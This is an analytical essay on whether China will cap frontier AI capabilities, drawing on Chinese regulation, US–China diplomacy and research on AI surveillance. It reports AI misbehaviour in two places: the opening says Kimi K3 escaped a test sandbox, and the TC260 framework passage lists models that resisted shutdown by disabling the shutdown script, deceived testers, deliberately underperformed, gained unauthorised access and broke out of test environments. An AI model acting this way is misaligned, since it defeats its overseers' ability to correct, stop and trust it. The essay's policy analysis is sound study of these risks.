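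Tegmark's side can reply that the internet had no goals of its own. Censors could block a website, and a company could withdraw a chatbot that gave a disloyal answer. A system that resisted withdrawal would be a different problem, and Chinese leaders no longer have to rely on American warnings about it. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed the isolated environment in which a British government institute was testing it. But officials may see an incident like this as a fault for engineers to fix. Guidelines from May 2026 tell Chinese developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, which assumes that control is achievable. Schaefer's reading of the second premise fits the record better than Tegmark's.

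Losing the race may also look as fatal as losing control. An older South China Morning Post commentary, *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, argues that Beijing must compete because the Americans and others are pursuing superintelligence, even at the risk of releasing a power it cannot control. The reply is that a rival's uncontrolled system would destroy the rival too, and that building a second one protects nobody. Racing makes sense only if someone can control the result, so this objection partly depends on rejecting the second premise. The objection is stronger for systems short of superintelligence. Chen Yixin named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as possible dangers to Chinese infrastructure, and a government that fears such American models has an immediate reason to want better ones. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, observes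 that China intends to advance on all AI fronts despite the ministry's fears.

Finally, every government has this motive. Tegmark himself says that uncontrolled AGI would overthrow the American government along with every other human power centre. An authoritarian ruler may feel the danger more keenly, because he expects to stay in office and often risks prison or death if he loses it, while an elected president leaves on a fixed date anyway. He also has fewer people to persuade before he can act. But the United States has heard these warnings for years without capping its laboratories. Musk founded an AI company in 2023 while he was giving them, so people can evidently believe in the danger and keep building.

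The motive is general, which also helps Tegmark's argument in one way. If American leaders fear for their own power, Beijing has some reason to expect them to stop, which makes the fourth premise easier to believe. President Trump's remark in November 2026 that superintelligence "may be too super" was at least a hint of such a fear, though Chinese leaders would probably want to see an American laboratory stop training first.

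## The case that it will restrain itself only in part

Several American specialists on China expect Beijing to regulate AI for its own reasons and to accept narrow understandings with Washington, but not to sign a binding limit on capability. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has developed this view furthest. His *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) reported that Beijing was giving AI safety a higher priority without separating it from geopolitical competition. The summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026 fits this view. The two governments agreed to hold talks and open a channel for reporting incidents. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither agreed to slow anything down.

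On this view, the party has reasons to regulate AI even if it does not fear superintelligence, and one of them is employment. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a fear of mass unemployment that has spread from ordinary people to, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. These officials also worry about how anxious the public has become. They seem less worried about a runaway system, because they trust the state's power to intervene. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. A government that thinks this way will regulate products and plan for emergencies, but it has little reason to stop its laboratories from building stronger models.

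### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes that the two countries pursue "AI safety in parallel". Each would keep developing AI while reducing the dangers at home for its own national security, regardless of what the other did. The most important decisions would therefore be domestic. Each government would have to get better at testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator, and at building safeguards against them.

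The two sides would warn each other of new threats and share methods of detecting and reducing dangerous capabilities. Officials would do this in the government dialogue, and researchers could discuss less sensitive matters in unofficial meetings. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer than their Chinese counterparts. Chinese officials have four years' experience of making companies register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from this without copying the censorship.

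Sharing test methods is risky because knowing how to test for an ability can help a laboratory build it. Sheehan's rule is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. If technical exchanges look too risky, the two sides can discuss only general approaches.

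The plan needs no treaty, because neither side would be restraining itself as a favour to the other, and it doesn't depend on trust. If Chinese officials said that they took a danger "very seriously", Americans would soon learn from detailed questions whether they had thought about it and started on safeguards. Sheehan expects that without such contact, leaders in each country will assume that the other is neglecting safety in order to win. He would also keep chips out of the talks. He says that a government that adopted safety measures only to get export controls loosened would do the work half-heartedly, and that the United States should walk away if looser controls are all China wants.

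Sheehan's plan avoids much of Dodge and Hochberg's case against treaties, because China would have nothing to sign and then break. But the plan is easy for Beijing to accept largely because it preserves China's strategic freedom. China's participation would therefore be weak evidence that it would accept anything more demanding.

### Rules that follow confidence

China has changed how strictly it regulates AI several times. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that these changes happen because the leadership loosens rules and uses technology to drive growth when it thinks China is technologically behind, and tightens control when it feels strong. They divide the record into four periods.

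From 2017 to early 2020, China was trying to catch up with the United States, and the state invested heavily and regulated little. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed China had largely caught up. The economy also recovered quickly from the first pandemic lockdown, growing 8.4 percent in 2021. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

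That confidence collapsed in late 2022. The United States restricted chip exports in October, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and China's growth for the year fell to 3.1 percent. In April 2023 the internet regulator still proposed that AI companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. After scholars objected publicly and companies lobbied quietly, the final rules in July were softer. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law. The fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and restored the leadership's confidence. Regulators soon required labels on AI-generated content, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

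This record is short for inferring a rule, since it contains only one full cycle from loose regulation to strict and back. The light regulation of 2017 also has a simpler explanation, which is that the technology was new and few people yet saw what to regulate. Until 2025, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so either could have been driving policy. Singer and Sheehan point out that AI companies were then strong while the economy was weak, and they decline to predict whether confidence or growth would matter more.

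### Whether 2026 fits

The events of 2026 mostly fit the pattern and suggest that confidence matters more than growth. At a briefing on 31 July, the state planning agency praised new Chinese models with a trillion parameters and promised to speed up an AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports stricter enforcement, particularly of the labelling rules. In October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes transferring the technology abroad from letting foreigners use it online. The tightening continued even though the economy was growing at 4.5 percent in the third quarter, well below its pace in the crackdown year of 2021.

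Other facts fit less well. The planning agency again promised faster legislation in November, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still had no national AI law. The agency's main job is economic planning, and Singer and Sheehan treat its growing role after 2022 as a sign of loosening, so a law it shapes may be friendly to developers. Fear could also explain some of the tightening. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the state security minister who named American models as possible dangers to Chinese infrastructure, called at about the same time for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. He was asking for more control because he felt exposed, but on Singer and Sheehan's account a government that feels exposed should loosen its rules.

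It is also unclear how strong China's leaders think they are. CAISI estimates that China is eight months behind the American frontier, while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months. With estimates this far apart, an observer could explain almost any new rule by calling Beijing either confident or anxious.

The bigger limitation is that tighter rules of this kind do not limit how capable models become. Labelling rules restrict products, and the draft export controls restrict who may receive the technology. The next step may be to restrict who may use the strongest models. In July, *China's Mythos Moment*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, set out three scenarios for what Beijing would do when a Chinese laboratory matched Anthropic's Mythos: an open release, a staged release that starts with ministries and trusted companies, and a secret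 model reserved for the state. The laboratory builds the model in all three. Of the four writers who gave odds, three put a staged release at between 45 and 65 percent, as the most likely outcome or tied for most likely, and the fourth leaned towards secrecy.

### What outside pressure does

If China regulates more when it feels strong, foreign attempts to make it feel weak may lead it to regulate less. The softening of the AI rules in 2023 is the best example. Singer and Sheehan say that the American chip controls of October 2022 had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. But nobody knew this at the time, and the controls looked like a threat to the whole industry. The leadership wanted to close the gap with the United States even if it had to give up some control.

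It is impossible to tell how much the chip controls contributed to China loosening its rules, because ChatGPT, an economic slump and street protests against pandemic lockdowns all came within a few months of them. China also tightened its rules in 2025 and 2026 while the United States kept restricting chips, so pressure does not always lead to loosening. It may do so only when Chinese companies seem to be failing. Supporters of the controls also argue that a loosely regulated China with weaker models could be less dangerous than a strictly regulated one with stronger models.

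Pressure can also make safety look like a foreign plot. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) compares Beijing's reactions to two sets of American proposals. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not respond. Amodei's September essay also warned about the Communist Party, and within days the foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that officials were responding mainly to the attack on the party. The essay was also more detailed and prominent than the earlier statements, which may explain some of the difference.

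They describe the wider Chinese technology and policy community as sceptical of a slowdown rather than opposed to it, and say some influential members have privately expressed interest in one. The public record since then is less encouraging. On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, quotes him opposing restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". He is objecting to any slowdown, and kinder wording from Americans would not address that objection.

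Salib's proposal to threaten China with throttling assumes that pressure has the opposite effect. He and Sheehan could both be right, because a threatened government might relax its rules at home while bargaining harder abroad.

### Assurances about the party's survival

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, apply similar reasoning to the party's fear for its survival. They thought in April 2025 that the party did not yet see AI as a threat to its rule, but that Chinese leaders would be more likely to see American AI as a mortal threat if the United States seemed to want it for military supremacy or for stirring up dissent inside China. Those leaders might then cut corners on safety, merge the country's AI efforts into one national champion, or bring forward an invasion of Taiwan. China could also build a giant data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than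 the United States could. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to assure Beijing that it does not intend to undermine the party's authority, which would give Chinese leaders "more breathing room" for precautions.

Tegmark expects the party to stop because it fears losing power to its own AI, whereas Brundage and Werner expect it to hurry because it fears losing power to American AI. An assurance from Washington would help by reducing the party's fear of American AI without reducing its fear of its own, which is a reason to slow down.

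The assurance is hard to make believable. A president cannot bind his successors, and senior Americans often talk as if the race will decide everything. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan recalls Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that if the United States loses to China in AI, it is all over. A Chinese official who hears this may well conclude that an American victory would be equally final for China. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage, and says that nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept.

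Even a believable assurance could make a treaty less attractive. Suppose that, in the earlier numerical example, an assurance made racing openly from behind worth 2 to China instead of 0 and changed nothing else. The chance of discovery needed to make China comply would rise from 40 to 50 percent, because China would have less to lose if the treaty collapsed. Brundage and Werner's proposal therefore works better as a way to encourage caution at home than as preparation for a treaty, although they also want verifiable commitments.

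### Too little for sceptics and for supporters of a halt

Sceptics of cooperation can object that parallel measures bind nobody. If a safety test held up an important Chinese model, Beijing could drop the test immediately without telling Washington. Sheehan answers that each country would adopt such measures for its own protection, and so would have reason to keep them. This is convincing for precautions that require little sacrifice. For example, China gains from knowing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, whatever American laboratories do.

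The case for voluntary restraint is much less convincing when restraint means giving up capability. If China cancelled a large training run by itself, it alone would lose ground, and it would still face the danger from American models. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Parallel safety lets each side know what the other is doing but does not constrain either, so it probably cannot produce a limit on capability.

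Sharing safety methods may also speed up the race. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can rely on American work on alignment and security. American help would then free them to spend more on capability. Sheehan would accept some of this because an accident with a Chinese model could also harm Americans.

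Supporters of a halt complain instead that both countries could follow Sheehan's plan faithfully and still race to superintelligence. Chinese developers are already discussing AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Sheehan agrees that nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so both governments might learn from better tests only that they were in trouble. He admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and says that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. But he doesn't say how they would know when to do so, and if AI were by then speeding up its own development, they might have only months.

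Wagman's proposal would fill that gap by having the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger enforceable brakes. China could keep building until a warning sign appeared, so it would give up little at first. But the commitment would still be a binding limit, and Sheehan thinks that kind of commitment is probably out of reach for now.

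## What China's AI safety rules restrain

China has regulated AI in more detail than most countries, but it has not capped what its own developers may build. Such a cap would settle whether Beijing would ever restrain itself. Many of China's documents have "AI safety" in the title, but specialists disagree about whether the phrase means protecting people from dangerous systems or protecting the Communist Party from dangerous content.

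### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* An official checking a chatbot's *anquan* may be looking for instructions for making a nerve agent, a leak of personal data or a disloyal remark about Taiwan. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also lists among AI's safety risks the possibility that certain countries may use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Under that definition, a chip shortage is a safety problem that China would address by acquiring more compute.

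"Controllable" (*kekong*) is just as ambiguous. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS explains that the word may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Foreign safety researchers tend instead to take it to mean that people can stop a system that misbehaves.

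The opposite term, "loss of control" (*shikong*), has no established definition for AI in Chinese writing, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing. In October 2026 the commerce ministry's spokesperson used the word to justify export controls on AI, biomedicine and solar technology. Solar panels can't act on their own, so here it probably meant technology falling into the wrong hands. The word alone therefore doesn't show whether a Chinese official who warns of *shikong* means AI escaping human control.

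### Rules on content

China's 2023 generative AI measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", a formula Webster traces to a 2014 declaration by Xi. The measures exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China needed breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software. He also called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, meaning a system that foreigners could not withhold. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* treats the phrase as a direct response to American technology controls. In the same session, Xi asked for risk monitoring and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable,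 this time using "controllable" in something closer to its ordinary sense. He used the word for both independence from foreign technology and safety, and the first aim requires stronger Chinese AI.

A month earlier the cyberspace regulator had released standards for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. Alex Colville describes them for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. Developers must filter their training data, standardise how workers label it, and test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. The questions cover 31 risks. Some would be familiar to any Western regulator, but the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", including harm to national unity and social stability.

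A body closely involved in the drafting helped write a set of sample questions that give a good idea of what the regulator wants. A model should know, for example, that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that negative foreign opinion of China can be a risk to national security. Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek answered with a template about the government's work for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones.

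These standards cover training, so they come closer to restraining capability than a rule about a chatbot's answers would. But the political filtering removes forbidden opinions rather than skills. The standards are also part of a licensing system, since a developer must meet them and file its model with the regulator before it can legally launch the model. The regulator could easily add questions about pathogens or hacking to the same test bank, but it would still be testing a model that the company had already trained.

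### How catastrophic risk entered the guidance

TC260 issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has published a new version each September since. Catastrophic risk became prominent in the second version, from 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the cyberspace regulator guided the work on that version, and two bodies under it, TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, released it. The acknowledgments list government-linked technical organisations, leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. These are the people who write China's technical standards, so the passages on catastrophe reflect more than the concerns of a few academics, though they are not statements by the party leadership.

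Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that extremists might use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive data in those fields out of training. It also recommends guarding against loss of control by having people make the final decision at critical stages and giving them "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version. The advice about weapons data comes closest to restraining capability, since a developer who followed it would build a model that was weaker in those fields, though the model could still improve in all others.

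Xi addressed the subject in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) calls it his most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xi made four observations (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). The first was about seizing a "rare, historic opportunity" for innovation and encouraging open source. In the second, on risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, presumably a complaint about American chip controls.

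Arcesati writes that Xi's closing call to forestall loss of control was his first known mention of that risk in AI specifically, although he had raised it for future technologies in general in January. She doubts that it proves concern about alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what people want. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is weak evidence of such concern. A flaw in a model's design would be an inherent risk, but TC260 uses the same categories and also counts biased training data and the loss of foreign chips as inherent risks.

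Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group considers the placement of the safety passage in Xi's speech more significant than its wording. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or include it in a brief catch-all reference, and she attributes the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier. Her explanation resembles the pattern Singer and Sheehan describe, in which confidence leads to regulation. She leaves open whether Beijing's motive is strategic or opportunistic. The timing of the speech suggests that Xi was not eager to slow AI developers down, since the Chinese company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model at around the same time. DigiChina's editors describe the timing as seemingly coordinated.

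Version 3.0 of the framework followed on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released it at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, again under the cyberspace regulator's guidance. The framework's fifth principle repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. But TC260 goes well beyond Xi in the preface, writing that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps make a better one, and that people should be alert to the possibility that AI's speed and direction will escape human foresight and control.

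The drafters are even more concrete about models that misbehave. They warn that a model pursuing a task may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. They cite examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user ordered a shutdown, by altering or disabling the shutdown script, much as o3 did in the Palisade tests. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. Western safety researchers would recognise this list, and it is hard to dismiss it as a euphemism for censorship.

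But TC260 names promoting AI innovation as the first priority and asks regulators to be tolerant towards research and development. It says China should study shared norms for catastrophic risks, but proposes no threshold at which a developer should stop. The framework has no legal force. On a Chinese current affairs programme reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a guide, but said regulators can also measure companies against it. A company that ignores it therefore takes some risk, even if it breaks no rule.

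### The binding rules of 2026

The most important new rule requires companies to register before they export any of 40 listed technologies. It took effect on 16 October under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from the commerce and science ministries. Twenty-three of them are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The requirement applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign ownership. The permanent export catalogue was still a draft, open to public comment until 15 November.

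The catalogue's strictest category bans the export of certain technologies, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code. The ministry's spokesperson said such tools could be used against infrastructure and defence systems, and that the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. The ban still allows this dangerous capability to exist within China. The state also doesn't seem eager to stop open release. Companies that publish AI technology as open source would get almost automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week of the notice, a state-affiliated account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

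Beijing had considered a stricter measure. In July, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The aim was to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology, which is a reason to guard strong models rather than to avoid building them.

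Webster infers from the continued open releases that officials have not seen the distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since the government could have stopped it. He does not expect fear of dissidents to change their minds. Getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks, the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone using one to mobilise people at scale would probably leave a trail. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt restrictions, although a joint American and British assessment had rated the best Chinese models well behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. If he is right, the government will tolerate open releases only until Chinese models become dangerous enough to worry it. Even then, its first remedy would be to stop companies publishing models.

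Inside China, the other binding rules of 2026 deal with products and harm. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the regulator sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on civil liability for such things as deepfakes, cloned voices and AI hallucinations (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). A provider of generative software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. But Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, points to an official commentary under which developers and providers owe a higher duty of care as their systems become more autonomous. That could make a company more careful with an agent it sells, but it would hardly affect one the company keeps in its own laboratory,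 because no customer could sue over it.

Officials have mostly addressed agents through guidance, including the May guidelines and an appendix on agents in version 3.0 of the framework. According to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the government is turning such principles into concrete rules that keep decisions in users' hands. The industry ministry is helping to build a national safety benchmark for large models, but the benchmark addresses data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

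### No cap on capability

The table sorts the main provisions by what they restrain. "Use" includes transfer to another country.

| Provision | What it restrains | Status | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Content; testing before release | Binding | Yes, through review of public services |
| Generative AI service standards, 2025 | Content, including training data; testing before release | Binding in practice, through filing | Yes, at launch |
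| Labelling rules, 2025 | Content | Binding | Yes, with sanctions against apps |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Use; testing; knowledge of weapons, a narrow limit on capability | Advisory | No |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Use | Advisory | No known cases |
| Supreme People's Court articles, September 2026 | Use, through liability for harm | Guidance for courts | Only after harm, case by case |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Use; testing | Advisory | No |
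| Export registration, October 2026 | Use (transfer abroad) | Binding | Companies have begun to register |
| Export catalogue, October 2026 | Use (transfer abroad) | Draft | Not yet |
| Company pledge, December 2024 | Testing | Voluntary | No outside enforcement |

None of the binding provisions limits how capable a model a Chinese company may train, and no other published Chinese rule is known to do so. There is no cap on compute, no permit requirement for large training runs and no list of abilities that oblige a developer to stop. Lu similarly wrote in DigiChina's collection in July that China emphasised the safety of applications and imposed only "modest requirements on foundation models", the large general models on which developers build products.

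Chinese officials could have secretly told a handful of laboratories to cap their models' capabilities. But the open releases of increasingly strong models make a strict secret cap unlikely, and a cap that outsiders could not see would do little to reassure a rival.

### What companies and institutes have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024. They promised to test models during development, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but the pledge sets no limit on the models' capabilities. Scott Singer of Carnegie saw a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville replies that ten of the seventeen also contributed to the regulator's standards, so the companies knew what kind of red-teaming the state expected. Both may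 be right, because a company can test whether a model is politically disloyal and also whether it helps users make pathogens.

The Chinese company Zhipu made a stronger promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Along with more than a dozen other companies, most of them Western, it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below thresholds it would define. This is conditional capability restraint, accepted voluntarily, but it has no legal force, and Zhipu did not publish its thresholds by the agreed date of February 2025. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for dangerous abilities, but it does not bind other developers.

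Several leading universities and research institutes set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It can bring experts together, advise the government and speak with foreign institutes, and its members can test models, but it cannot license a model, demand access to one or stop a training run. If its members found that a Chinese system was dangerous, they would have to persuade a ministry to act.

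### Two readings

In 2025, Colville criticized what he saw as wishful thinking, including Sheehan's 2024 article and a statement by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville argued that the regulator's standards put political security first, and that some of what Beijing calls safety is unsafe by the norms of freer societies.

Colville has the stronger argument about binding rules, and Sheehan and Singer largely concede it. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI regulations, and they expect it to stay in the foreground. Enforcement in 2026 is consistent with that view. But Colville's evidence cannot show that officials care only about content. He looked at content standards and asked chatbots political questions, so he was bound to find political control. His article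 also came before versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, which cover models that deceive their testers, a risk that officials concerned only with censorship would be unlikely to include.

Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 of the framework was aimed mainly at Chinese readers, because the regulator launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. They also expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. The first framework provided a precedent. TC260 published it in September 2024 and a plan for the necessary standards in January 2025, and some of the labelling standards were in force by that autumn.

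But labelling was an easy case, because it also helps the state police information. A better test is whether regulators also turn advice that serves no political purpose into binding rules, such as the advice to remove weapons data from training or build circuit breakers. More than a year after version 2.0, no binding rule on either is publicly known. This is only weak evidence against the optimistic reading, because a standard for circuit breakers may be harder to write than one for watermarks.

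Even if Carnegie's reading is entirely right, the policy it describes would not restrain AI capabilities. Sheehan and Singer say officials prefer "light-touch" technical standards and model evaluations, which would let China manage the dangers while it keeps developing AI. In 2025 they judged that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. Kendra Schaefer, the Trivium consultant who doubted that fear would stop the party, still expects tighter rules after Xi's speech, with more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release.

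The next real evidence may come from standards that Chinese officials announced in November 2026. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) says the standards cover the whole life of an AI system but have no date or numerical measure so far. Rules for the development stage could require a laboratory to test a model during training and stop if the model showed a dangerous ability. They could equally require better records and cleaner data.

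## Whether AI strengthens or threatens an authoritarian ruler

China has not capped AI, perhaps partly because the AI its rulers already use helps keep them in power. Chinese police have used facial recognition since the 2010s, and economists have measured its effect on protest. Tegmark and Harari warn that AI could escape a ruler's control or manipulate him, but these warnings are forecasts rather than observed effects.

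### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a global database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts for the names of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software. Police and other public security bodies had signed about 28,000 contracts with these companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

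A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a county and a province) led its security agencies to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used a statistical procedure to pick out the weather conditions that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then compared how much unrest the same weather produced in prefectures with more and less AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI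 reduced the effect of weather that favoured protest by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras reduced it by about half. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible, rather than generally well-run local government. The estimate of a quarter is rough, because the margin of error around it runs from about zero to about a half in the simplest version of the calculation.

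The purchases also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had released about 10 more software products each, an increase of 49 percent, and the contract had tripled their likelihood of starting to export. The extra products included software for commercial customers. A likely explanation is that a contract gives a company money and police data, and the company can reuse what it learns. Repression thus encouraged innovation, which in turn made repression more effective.

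The study by Beraja and colleagues is the best evidence that an authoritarian government would lose something by limiting AI, but it concerns facial recognition, a fairly modest technology. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Facial recognition in the period they studied also needed a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier model, so police could keep using it under a cap on the largest training runs.

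### What stronger models would add

More recent writers disagree about how much further surveillance can go. Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School argues in *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, that the party used to punish dissent after it appeared and now watches society continuously. By combining police records with data from commercial platforms, officials can see which grievances are spreading and who is spreading them. In Xinjiang, the authorities used an algorithm to help decide whom to imprison, indoctrinate or keep under surveillance. Bequelin expects newer AI to strengthen these powers.

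Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, are more sceptical. They accept that AI is good at recognising someone the police already have on file. In Moscow, the metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. But they doubt that AI can pick unknown dissidents out of a population, because dissidents are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime and that a system classifies people correctly 99 percent of the time. In a city of a million, it would catch 99 of the 100 real threats and also flag 9,999 innocent people. The police would make enemies if they pursued everyone on the list, but they would miss more real opponents if they made the system less sensitive.

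Greater accuracy would change this arithmetic, though Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can. A system that was right 99.99 percent of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people in the same city. Some errors would remain, because people adapt by using code words or leaving their phones at home. Still, a ruler troubled by false alarms has a reason to want a more capable model.

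Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression also weakens AI censorship, because people become careful about what they write, which leaves less useful information in the training data. The Carnegie Endowment adds that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to evade detection. Censors could train their systems on posts from freer platforms such as X, but people there may discuss politics differently.

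There is less evidence on propaganda. Yang and a co-author point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that AI developed in democracies also learns from text shaped by foreign censorship and propaganda. An authoritarian government may therefore influence chatbots abroad without building a strong model of its own.

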